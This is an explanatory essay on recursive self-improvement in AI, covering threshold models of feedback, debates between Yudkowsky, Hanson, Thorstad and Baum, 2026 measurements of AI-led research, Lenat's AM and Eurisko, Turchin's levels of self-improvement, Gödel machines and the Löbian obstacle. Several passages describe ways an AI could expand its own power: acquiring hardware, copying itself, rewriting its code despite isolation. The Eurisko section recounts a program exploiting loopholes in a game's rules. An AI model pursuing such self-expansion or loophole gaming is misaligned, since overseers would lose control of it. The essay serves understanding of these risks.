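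Hall expected progress to be slow, partly because automatic programming was then among the least developed areas of AI. He predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". He was wrong about the order, since by 2026 AI agents could do much of the programming in AI research, though they still couldn't do other parts of it. It may therefore be too simple to treat ability as a single scale with a threshold for self-improvement.

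### Two models of a threshold

Simple arithmetic helps to show what a threshold would require. Let the *feedback multiplier*, k, be the size of the further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible. Suppose that a program gains one unit of ability, and that k is always 0.5. The first gain makes possible another of half a unit, which makes possible a quarter of a unit, and so on. For any k below 1, the total is

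1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

With k at 0.5 the total is 2, so self-improvement only doubles the original gain. With k at 0.9 the total is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. If k is exactly 1, every round adds another full unit forever. If k is above 1, each round adds more than the one before, and the total grows without limit.

A program just below the limit can look a lot like one just above it. After ten gains, a program with k at 0.9 has added about 6.5 units and one with k at 1.1 has added about 16. The difference is noticeable but not dramatic, yet the first program will never get past 10 and the second will grow without end. Telling them apart early requires measuring k quite accurately.

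This model has no threshold of ability. Since k is constant, a stupid program and a brilliant one with the same k have the same prospects. A threshold appears only if more capable systems get more out of each improvement.

Suppose instead that an improvement of size *s* makes possible another of size *s*²/10. The multiplier is now *s*/10, so it rises with the size of the improvement. The successive improvements are as follows:

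| First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 12.1 | 14.6 | 21.4 | 46.0 | 211 |

A small difference in the first improvement can determine whether growth continues. Growth that starts with an improvement of 9 dies out after adding about 30 units in total, while growth that starts with 11 continues, and its next step after those in the table is about 4,500.

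In this model, if programmers can turn a first improvement of 9 into one of 11, the program needs no further help. This is the best case for seed AI, because people would have to help only at the start. But the square and the number 10 are arbitrary. Nobody has shown that self-improving programs follow such a rule, and if they do, the threshold could be far above anything people can reach.

Both models also leave out the fact that easy improvements run out. Suppose k starts at 1.5 but falls by 10% after each round. The gains grow for four rounds and then shrink, and they total about 20 times the first gain. If k starts at 3 and falls at the same rate, the total is about 4,200 times the first gain. Neither process goes on forever, but the larger one could easily take a program from stupid to brilliant. When k can fall, how far it exceeds 1, and for how long, matters more than whether it ever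 does.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that recursive improvement in AI could in principle produce faster than exponential growth, but that in finite systems various kinds of friction usually bend such growth into an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows at what point this would happen when AI does AI research.

### How good are the returns?

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is the most detailed attempt to think about k for self-improving AI. Yudkowsky asks what an AI would get back from investing its intelligence in more intelligence. He illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. In the reactor, k was the average number of neutrons that each neutron produced through fission. More uranium raised k, and neutron-absorbing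 rods lowered it. As the team drew out a rod in stages, the neutron level rose each time and then leveled off. After the last pull it kept rising, doubling every two minutes, until they shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

In that reactor, k was only 1.0006. The reaction grew slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and without them k would have been below 1. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on k. An AI that can improve itself by editing software has much shorter rounds than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

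In one of the three possibilities Yudkowsky describes for AI, k is well below 1 and the result is an "intelligence fizzle". For many problems, exponentially more computation brings only a steady rise in performance, so *w* units of work might return only log(*w*). With base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work would return 3 units. If the AI adds these to its effort, the return rises to 3.0013, and further rounds make almost no difference.

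If k is slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the growth of the world economy. Yudkowsky attributes this view to the economist Robin Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, although it is full of intelligent people who reinvest what they discover. In Yudkowsky's summary, Hanson objects that no single AI would matter much beside an economy of over seven billion people. Each AI would contribute little to AI research, so most of its improvements would come from the rest of the world. Growth might still become very fast, and Hanson predicted that the economy would double in a month to a year.

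Yudkowsky himself argues for an "intelligence explosion", with k well above 1 and short rounds. People have never reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in larger or faster brains. An AI could do this by buying more hardware, and could also rewrite its own basic algorithms. Past economic growth would then be a poor guide to how fast an AI would improve, because human brains stayed the same throughout that growth.

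This is a good reply to the claim that machines must grow as economies have grown. It is not evidence that k would be large, since the ability to reinvest does not guarantee a good return. Hanson's comparison also needs updating, because a company can now run thousands of copies of an AI instead of relying on one, and their combined work could be a large part of all AI research. The copies would still depend on chips, electricity and money from the rest of the economy, as Hanson would expect.

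Thorstad objects more generally to the growth that an intelligence explosion requires. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he warns against extending a curve just because it is steep now. A 1960 model fitted the growth of world population very well and implied that the population would be infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and demographers came to expect a peak of around 11 billion.

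He expects the growth of machine intelligence to slow as well. Drug research has become less productive, as has research on computer chips. Every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He thinks more intelligent researchers would face the same trend, because the remaining problems are themselves harder. Bottlenecks also limit growth. If an AI made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the whole process would be only ten times as fast.

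Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in Elo, the standard rating of players' strength. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale. An advantage of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so a program that gains 400 points every decade multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about ten each decade. Its progress is linear in Elo but exponential in odds, and both are natural scales. Chess ratings therefore can't establish whether returns to intelligence are poor or good. The value of k depends on how much a better AI adds to AI research.

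*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mostly supports Thorstad on the shape of the growth. Models in which intelligence becomes infinite on a certain date usually treat improvement as continuous, but it comes in rounds that each take time. If every round takes at least a day, only a finite number fit into 18 months, and each adds only a finite amount. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but intelligence couldn't become infinite in that time. The shortest possible round is an important practical limit, because designing new chip-making equipment may take decades and training a new model may take months.

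Self-improvement could be enormous even if it stopped far short of infinity. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, a decade's progress would take one year. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not severely threaten progress that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His objections are strong against growth through many orders of magnitude, but they don't rule out a shorter burst.

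They are also less relevant to a seed that is still weak than to one that has become strong. A seed that has just started can still make the easiest improvements, so its k might be higher at first than later. But its programmers are more capable and would find many of the same improvements. A weak seed contributes only if it can find improvements they have missed, or find improvements with much less effort.

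### Measurements from 2026

In 2026 AI companies and outside researchers began to measure how much AI contributes to its own development. In September Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index for its Claude models, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", which means it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

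This is a rapid change, but the index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If tasks that made up 26% of researchers' time took no time, and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it found no sustained twofold acceleration. The index is also a prototype that relies on the company's internal messages and documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to assess AI's work.

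Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. Their test is whether AI progress would accelerate even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. To measure ability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The calculation has three parts:

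1. *The return to research* is the percentage improvement in algorithms that comes from 1% more research effort. Algorithms need about a third as much computation each year to reach the same ability, and research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so they put this at 1.
2. *The response of ability to better algorithms* is about 6.5. At this rate, algorithms that are three times as efficient raise a model's score by about 7 points.
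3. *The response of research to ability* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. This is the least certain number, so they ask how large it would have to be.

The product of the three numbers plays the same role as k in the first model. For it to exceed 1, the last number must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

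Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a rough estimate of the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's technical staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. An average of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

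At 9% per point, k is about 0.6. Feedback this strong would make progress a little over twice as fast as outside inputs alone would, by the formula 1/(1 − k), but it would not be self-sustaining. The real value may well be lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high because it comes from people judging their own productivity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers more widely and got estimates of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point.

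Other uncertainties work in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. If that is right and the other numbers stay the same, the required gain falls from 15% per point to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. The benefit of each point has probably also risen over time, so the average since early 2025 may understate the present value. The calculation is a reasonable argument that the feedback was below the threshold, but not a strong one.

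Even a value above 1 might not last. If an AI system spends equal amounts of computation on two processes, and AI researchers can improve only one of them, then reducing that process's computation to almost nothing halves the total, and further work on it achieves very little. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They consider such spurts very likely, because AI should be better at improving things that are easy to check, such as the speed of a program, than at choosing a new design for a model. Experiments could be another bottleneck, because many more AI researchers might have to wait for the same computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments.

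*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that whether growth explodes depends on the entire relationship between ability and improvement, including at levels of ability that nobody has reached. A measurement at today's level is therefore evidence, but it cannot confirm or rule out an explosion.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what AI agents still lack as researchers. The experiment used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each question went to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional money for computing. A researcher who had co-written the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

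The agents were very good engineers. With almost no technical help, they searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The main problem was judgment. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human authors, but gave them up after small, inadequate tests. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and the reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to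 start again with a better design. A run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of AI development needs research of this kind and how much is steady work on a clear numerical target, which agents already do well. Poor judgment may not slow the loop much if most progress comes from such targets. But if progress depends on choosing good questions and abandoning bad ideas, faster engineering will help only until those choices become the bottleneck.

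All of these measurements concern frontier models, the most capable systems available, which have learned from a vast amount of human writing. They work inside organizations where people choose the goals, supervise the work and pay for the computers. Staff numbers at the leading companies also grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, which means that much of the recent progress came from outside the loop. Even if k rose above 1 under these conditions, a weak program might still be unable to start the process alone. It would have to choose its own goals and recognize its own failures, which the agents in the experiment could not do reliably even though they had far more knowledge than a weak program would.

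## Learning within a fixed design versus changing the design

AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without changing the way it learned, and a student can master physics without changing how neurons work. The builders of a seed want the program to improve the part of itself that makes the improvements, which is less common. Writers disagree about how much this differs from ordinary learning.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

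Yudkowsky drew the distinction in 2002 by dividing a self-improving process into an improver and the content it works on. In *weak self-improvement*, the content grows but the improver's intelligence stays roughly constant. Growth can still speed up, because each piece of content may make the next one easier to find. In *strong self-improvement*, changes to the content also make the improver more intelligent.

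Self-improvement can be compared to investment. *Sustained Strong Recursion* describes a man who buys a ten-year bond for $10,000 and plans to spend the $500 it pays him each year. His income has gone up once and will then stay the same. If he could reinvest the interest at the same 5%, he would have about $26,500 after twenty years. This is like weak self-improvement, because his money grows faster and faster while the interest rate stays the same. It would be closer to strong self-improvement if his growing wealth also raised the rate by half a percentage point each year, which would leave him with about $64,000.

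Yudkowsky's examples of weak self-improvement are human evolution and human culture. In evolution, the improver was natural selection and the content was genes. Adaptations for language and intelligence opened up further possibilities, but selection itself did not become smarter. In culture, the improver is the human brain and the content is knowledge. Arithmetic made algebra easier to discover, but the people who discovered algebra had much the same brains as ancestors who could barely count.

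A neural network in training also improves weakly, because its weights change with each batch of examples but the rule for changing them does not. A program that edits its own learning rule can improve how it learns. Suppose a program estimates a quantity by moving its estimate 10% of the way toward each accurate measurement. After ten measurements, 35% of the original error remains. If the program tries moving 50% of the way, finds that this works better and adopts it, ten measurements leave only 0.1%. With the new rule, it will learn other quantities faster too.

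Yudkowsky used the distinction to warn against predicting a seed's progress from history. Natural selection and the human brain were already powerful improvers, but a seed would start as a very weak one. Its growth might therefore be slower than exponential at first and faster than exponential later. When an AI improves one of its components, it becomes partly the cause of that component, so if it later gets smarter it may be able to improve the component again, though a second improvement does not guarantee a third.

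### A mind with a simple top level

The computer scientist Eric Baum questioned the distinction in 2006, and Yudkowsky answered him point by point on a mailing list. Baum suggested that the top level of an intelligent system may know very little. His example was the auctioneer in a *Hayek system*, a program in which many small modules bid for the right to act. The auctioneer only has to pick the highest bid and needs no information about what the modules do. The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued that no central planner could know enough to run an economy, and Baum thought a mind cannot have a very smart top level for much the same reason.

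Baum argued that even if someone found a way to keep improving the top level, one could probably get an equally powerful intelligence by leaving it fixed forever and adding better modules underneath. He thought evolution had worked this way. Bacteria already had a simple unit that picked the best alternative according to signals of pain and reward, and later evolution mostly improved the information that reached this unit. Baum also thought that culture changes how people think. For example, people invented the axiomatic method, and those who learn it can reason in ways that others cannot. He therefore saw no real distinction between weak and strong self-improvement.

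Yudkowsky agreed that the top level cannot be as smart as the whole system if the other levels do any of the thinking, but he did not accept that it has to be simple. The "uppermost level" of a market economy is far more complex than any human planner, so one could equally say that planned economies failed because their top level was too simple. He also doubted that the human brain has a single top level, since the limbic system, the prefrontal cortex and the cerebellum each have a central role.

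His main reply was that the top level matters little here, because an AI could apply its entire intelligence to itself. In Baum's own example, a module might learn to write better modules, and those might write even better ones, while the auctioneer kept picking the highest bid.

This answers Baum's objection but is a problem for Yudkowsky's definition, because such a system would improve strongly and still have a fixed part that decides which modules act. The program that edits its learning rule also needs a fixed part to compare the old rule with the new one. A fixed part therefore does not make a process weak. It matters more how much of the search for improvements happens in parts that can change.

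Yudkowsky also argued that, in changing a mind's design, "the further down you reach, the more power." Thinking cannot make people's neurons run at 200 million cycles a second instead of 200, or give them a hundred times as much brain. He expected equally large gains from changing the brain's "firmware", the built-in software that people cannot change by thinking. Carving "try to falsify your theories" on a rock does nothing, but a person who hears it may learn something important about how to think. Such advice works only because the brain already has the machinery to use it.

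Baum used "lower levels" to mean modules below the decision-maker, which a mind could add by learning, while Yudkowsky meant the hardware and built-in code that every module runs on. Changing the hardware or built-in code affects everything at once, so Yudkowsky is right that it offers more power, but a mistake can also break everything.

His 2002 paper uses the genetic code as an example. Cells use this code to translate DNA into proteins, and it has 64 three-letter "words" for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Evolution could make new kinds of protein by giving one of the spare words to a new amino acid. In a complex organism, however, this would ruin proteins everywhere unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. A good designer could plan all those changes together, but a weak seed could not, so it may have access to its lowest levels long before it can change them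 safely.

### Is intelligence NP-hard to find?

Baum and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how hard it is to find better designs for a mind. Baum thought that writing the software of intelligence is *NP-hard*, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. An example of an NP-hard problem is finding a way to set 100 switches that meets a long list of conditions on how they may be combined. A computer can check one setting almost instantly, but there are more than 10<sup>30</sup> settings. Nobody has found a method that quickly solves every problem of this kind, and most computer scientists suspect that none exists.

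If better minds are this hard to find, self-improvement might soon become impossibly slow. Baum thought humans had made progress because language let millions or billions of brains work on the problem and pass on small improvements.

Yudkowsky replied that this is not how NP-hard problems behave. A search through 10<sup>44</sup> possibilities, the figure he used, would exhaust the settings of only about 146 switches, which is nowhere near enough to find something as large as the human brain. Evolution built each improvement on earlier ones, and the later steps did not take exponentially more generations. If every intelligent design were exponentially hard to find, all organisms before humans would have had no intelligence, and evolution would have hit on the human brain by luck. Yudkowsky accepted that finding *optimal* intelligence is NP-hard, and said it is probably beyond any computer.

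He went too far in claiming that improvements on NP-hard problems do not add up. Finding the shortest route through many cities is NP-hard, yet a program can start with a bad route, keep exchanging pairs of legs whenever that makes the route shorter, and usually finish within several percent of the shortest length. The hard part is guaranteeing the best route on every map. This also undermines Baum's argument, because a problem can be NP-hard even when good solutions are easy to find.

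Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution still holds after this correction. Small changes to existing designs did lead to human intelligence, so at least that part of the search was not hopelessly hard. The next part may be harder, because the designs evolution was improving may have been so inefficient that there were plenty of big gains to find, a point Yudkowsky credits to Justin Corwin. Yudkowsky expected that an AI would still make an enormous leap before it reached the hard part. He may be right, but we cannot tell from evolution's record how far away the hard part is.

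### AM, a program that invented mathematics

Two programs by the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat tested some of these ideas. The first, AM (1976), searched for interesting ideas in mathematics. It started with concepts from elementary set theory and 243 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, for choosing what to try next and judging whether the results were interesting.

AM started with concepts about sets, moved on to numbers, and arrived at prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. It also found a use for the conjecture. Given angles of 0°, 1° and every prime number of degrees up to 180°, one can add two of them to get within one degree of any angle up to 180°. Most of AM's other concepts were well known or useless. For example, it invented an operation that tests whether two things are equal and puts the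 answer, "true" or "false", into a set.

AM eventually stopped producing good ideas. Its heuristics suited the subjects it started with, and it could not discover powerful new ones for the subjects it reached later. Lenat thought he could solve this by making heuristics one more subject for the program to explore. *EURISKO* (1983) explains why this turned out to be much harder than he expected.

AM stored its concepts as short pieces of code in the programming language LISP, and it invented new concepts by altering that code. Suppose a LISP function tests whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items, then doing the same with the rest of each list. Without the comparison of items, the function tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is a step toward the idea of number. Small changes like this often produced something meaningful because LISP is closely related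 to mathematics. But when Lenat applied the same kinds of change to heuristics written in LISP, the new heuristics were almost always useless or harmful.

Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, recall the earlier explanation that AM drew its power from its large body of heuristics. In the later explanation, much of the credit goes to LISP, because those heuristics worked as well as they did only because the language happened to suit mathematics. AM's programmer had chosen LISP, and AM could not switch to a better language when it needed one.

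### Eurisko, whose heuristics could change heuristics

Lenat then designed a new language for heuristics and used it in AM's successor, Eurisko. He divided each heuristic into dozens of "slots" instead of writing it as one lump of code. Some slots held the conditions for using the rule, some held the actions to take, and others recorded how long it took to run or how useful it had been. Changing one slot usually produced a rule that still made sense. Eurisko stored heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so a heuristic that could modify a number or a spaceship could also modify another heuristic.

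Eurisko's most famous success was in a war game called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, subject to more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had 50 parameters with about ten possible values each, which allows some 10<sup>50</sup> designs for a single ship. Lenat typed in 146 concepts to describe the game and gave Eurisko a reasonable fleet of twenty large ships to start from. The program then repeated these steps:

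1. Alter the fleet and simulate a battle between the new version and an older one.
2. Compare the winner with the loser, and propose several general rules that would favor the winner.
3. Test the rules against earlier battles. If more than one passes, design fleets that each follow one rule and break the others, and let them fight.
4. Use the rules that survive to guide the next alterations.

The alterations were random at first, but Eurisko soon found that fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships and heavier armor. It also found a more general rule, that the best choice was usually close to an extreme but not quite at it. It entered the 1981 national tournament with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. Most opponents had about 20 large ships. In the first exchange of fire, Eurisko typically lost about 15 ships and its opponent five. After four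 exchanges, it had 46 left and its opponent had one. Eurisko won the tournament, and it won again in 1982 with a very different fleet after the organizers changed the rules.

Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in the game's rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledged that little of this would apply to real navies. He thought Eurisko did well partly because few people had explored the game's possibilities and because the program had no common sense to limit what it tried.

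Lenat also did much of the work himself. Eurisko used 1,300 hours of computer time on the game, and about every 12 hours he reviewed the results, removing heuristics that seemed wrong or undesirable and rewarding those he liked. A human was therefore part of the evaluator throughout. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40%, and said neither could have won alone. The percentages are only his impression, but he had more reason than anyone to favor the program.

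In mathematics, Eurisko started with about 200 concepts and considered another thousand in about 500 hours. Both Lenat and the program rated 200 of these interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new types of slot. One heuristic was to look for a fast method before calculating the inverse of a function. Eurisko had found that multiplying numbers is quick but factoring one in every possible way is slow. But none of the new heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that great mathematicians might have left little in these subjects for such a program to find.

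Eurisko could also edit its own control code, which chose a task, carried it out and reviewed the result. Lenat had stored this code in a form designed to make meaningful changes possible. But he reports that the program's changes always caused bugs, because Eurisko contained too little knowledge about programming or learning. Deeper changes may be more powerful, as Yudkowsky argues, but Eurisko was not intelligent enough to benefit from them.

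Eurisko's tournament victories are fairly good evidence that its discoveries were useful, since Lenat did not control the opponents or the rules. It is harder to say what produced those discoveries. Ritchie and Hanna's *AM* (1984) criticized AI researchers for building impressive programs without making their theoretical content clear, and used the program AM as its example. It found the program's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Without knowing exactly how a program works, other researchers cannot tell how much it discovered and how much its programmer built in.

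The computer scientist Tom Dietterich considered AM a success because its behavior was new and interesting, but a failure of method because nobody ran follow-up experiments to find out why it succeeded and failed. Lenat's explanation about LISP is plausible, but he arrived at it after the fact. A researcher could have tested it by giving AM the same heuristics and storing its concepts in a different language.

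Few researchers built on the programs. Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared." *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) criticized Lenat for not releasing the source code and reported no known confirmation of the results. AM and Eurisko therefore show that heuristics can improve heuristics a little, with regular human help, but they are poor evidence about how far such a process could go.

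### Which parts can a system change?

Eurisko could change some parts of itself much better than others. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) lists the main things a self-improving AI might change: its hardware, its learned knowledge, its code, its goals, and the number of copies of itself. The following table applies this list to three examples.

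| System | Hardware | Learned knowledge | Code or method of learning | Goals | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Eurisko | No | Yes | Heuristics yes, control code only with bugs | Only its ratings of what is worth pursuing | No |
| Human culture | Tools and computers, but not brains | Yes | Methods of study, but not neurons | Yes | Yes, as populations grow |

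The changes a system can make to itself depend on its situation as well as its ability. An AI that its developers have isolated from the outside world cannot buy hardware and would have trouble copying itself. If its computer keeps code separate from working memory, the AI may be unable to rewrite its code. Turchin thinks such an AI would do better to work out rules about its own rules, as Eurisko did.

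Deep changes are also risky. A program that alters the code it is running may crash, so Turchin expects an AI to edit a copy and then test it. Even small changes take a lot of testing. He says that showing a new chess program is 1% better takes more than 10,000 games, or about a day on a home computer. Ten thousand games may be too few, because two equally good programs would often finish as far apart as 5,050 wins to 4,950. The same winning percentage would be reasonably convincing after about 40,000 games.

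Turchin argues that an AI could nevertheless become very capable without any recursive self-improvement. He counts about thirty kinds of change and assumes that each doubles the AI's power only once. If the gains multiply, the total is 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion. But this result depends almost entirely on assuming that the gains are independent. If only ten were independent, the total would be 1,024. The gains also measure different things, such as a computer's speed and the number of books a program has read. A billion is therefore not a useful estimate, although Turchin is right that several modest gains can combine into a large one.

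His list also shows that weak and strong self-improvement are hard to separate sharply, because even the standard examples of weak self-improvement partly improve the process that improves them. Turchin points out that learning and rewriting a program, which people usually treat as different, are similar in a neural network, since its weights determine what it does, much as code would. AlphaGo Zero's learning rule never changed, but its network helped produce its own training targets, so part of the process that improved it also got better. The scientific method has made people better at finding knowledge, and evolution has produced organisms that it can improve more easily.

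Yudkowsky's own writings draw the line between weak and strong self-improvement in slightly different places. In a February 2002 message, he discussed three kinds of self-modification that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had described. In the first, as in the human brain, the basic learning mechanisms stay fixed while the mind learns better high-level ways of learning. In the second, the mind can alter its neurons or add new chemical signals, and in the third it can replace them with entirely different structures. Yudkowsky classed the first as weak and the other two as strong. Eurisko's new heuristics were weak self-improvement by this standard, because the program underneath them stayed the same, but strong by the definition in his paper, because better heuristics made Eurisko better at finding new ones.

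The difference is therefore better seen as one of degree. It depends on how much of the improver a system's gains can affect, and on how much further improvement they bring, which is the feedback multiplier k. Eurisko's gains affected a large part of its improver, but its k was evidently low, since its new heuristics did not produce better ones at a growing rate. AlphaGo Zero could change much less of its improver and still became far better at Go than any human.

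Yudkowsky's 2002 paper describes four stages of self-improvement. At first, an AI has a few fixed routines for improving itself and stops when it has used them up. At the second stage, it can find more improvements with more computing power, but steady gains require exponentially more of it. At the third, it can always find many small improvements, but only its programmers can make it smart enough to find new kinds. At the fourth, its own improvements sometimes make it smart enough to do so. Eurisko was probably around the third stage. It added a few new types of slot to its language, but Lenat had designed that language himself after AM stopped producing new ideas.

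## Programs that rewrite themselves, by proof and by trial

Eurisko's failure to edit its own control code suggests that a program may need to understand itself before it can improve itself. On the strictest view, it should prove that a change will help before making it. Evolution works without proof, since changes happen blindly and the ones that work persist. Researchers have designed self-rewriting programs that rely on proof and others that rely on trial, but only the latter have achieved much so far.

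### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes the strict version, a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on formal statements that refer to themselves inspired the design.

The machine starts with a program for acting in the world, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and another program that searches for proofs. It also starts with axioms, the statements that its proofs may assume. These describe:

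- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory
- the machine's own initial code
- whatever its designers know about the environment
- the costs of its actions, and a *utility function* that measures success, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life

Putting a full description of the code inside the code sounds circular, but it causes no problem, because a program can contain instructions for printing itself. The machine then runs as follows:

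1. The first program acts in the world while the proof searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove theorems about them.
2. The searcher proves that switching to one of these rewrites at a particular time gives a higher expected utility than carrying on with the present code.
3. The machine checks that there is still time to switch at that moment, and then runs the rewrite.
4. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

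"Carrying on" includes searching further and perhaps switching to something better later. Suppose the expected total reward is 100 if the machine never changes, 110 if it makes a certain rewrite now, and 120 if it searches for another hour. The machine will not make the rewrite, although 110 is better than 100. Schmidhuber calls its rewrites globally optimal because it never accepts a small gain that would make it miss a larger one.

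This guarantee depends on the axioms and covers only the rewrites that the machine makes. It therefore holds even for a Gödel machine that never finds a proof and so never changes.

Some rewrites are easy to prove useful. Schmidhuber's examples include doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher, which is worth a brief interruption whatever the exact utilities are. In another example, pressing a lever repeatedly earns the maximum reward, but the machine's initial program has a long set-up phase before it does anything. A short proof could show that the machine should skip the set-up and start pressing the lever.

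Most useful changes to software are much harder to analyze. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a program that writes code. A tool designed for one setup may confuse the program in another, even though adding it seems certain to help. The effect depends on the tasks and on how the language model inside the program was trained, and nobody knows how to write axioms that cover either.

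The search for proofs is also slow. The initial searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, and gives each program a share of the time that shrinks quickly as the program gets longer. Schmidhuber proves that this method is slower than the best proof-generating program by at most a constant factor, however hard the problem. But the constant can be enormous. If there are 50 possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets a share of 1 in 50<sup>20</sup>, so finding its proof could take about 10<sup>34</sup> times as long as running that program alone. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it would first have to find a proof for the rewrite with the slow one.

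Even with unlimited time, some useful rewrites may be impossible to prove useful, because Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. This does not worry Schmidhuber, who says that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". That is a poor reply, because people often improve programs without proofs, by running the new version and seeing whether it works better.

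According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible Gödel machine "remained elusive" until powerful language-model agents appeared, and the Darwin Gödel Machine then replaced proof with testing. The original design is still a clear example of a limited start, because its programmers could write and understand all of the initial code, which needs little knowledge and can perform badly. The machine has an exact description of itself, but it must still work out which changes would help, and doing so by proof is usually impractical.

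### The Löbian obstacle

Proof has a further problem when a machine considers building a successor that reasons as it does. Suppose a machine acts only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action is good, and it could build a faster successor that follows the same rule in T. The first machine cannot check all the successor's actions in advance, because the successor is supposed to think of things the first machine has not. It therefore needs a general guarantee that any action T proves good really is good.

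This seems harmless, since the machine already relies on T. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules it out. For any statement S:

If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S.

Let S be "it is good to erase my own memory". If T could prove the general guarantee, it could prove the guarantee for S, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove S. The same argument works for any other action. A system that could prove all its own proofs trustworthy would therefore approve every action, good or bad. Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

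T can often prove that a weaker formal system is trustworthy, so the machine could build a successor that uses the weaker system. But that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor. After enough generations, little reasoning power would be left, but a seed needs its reasoning power to grow.

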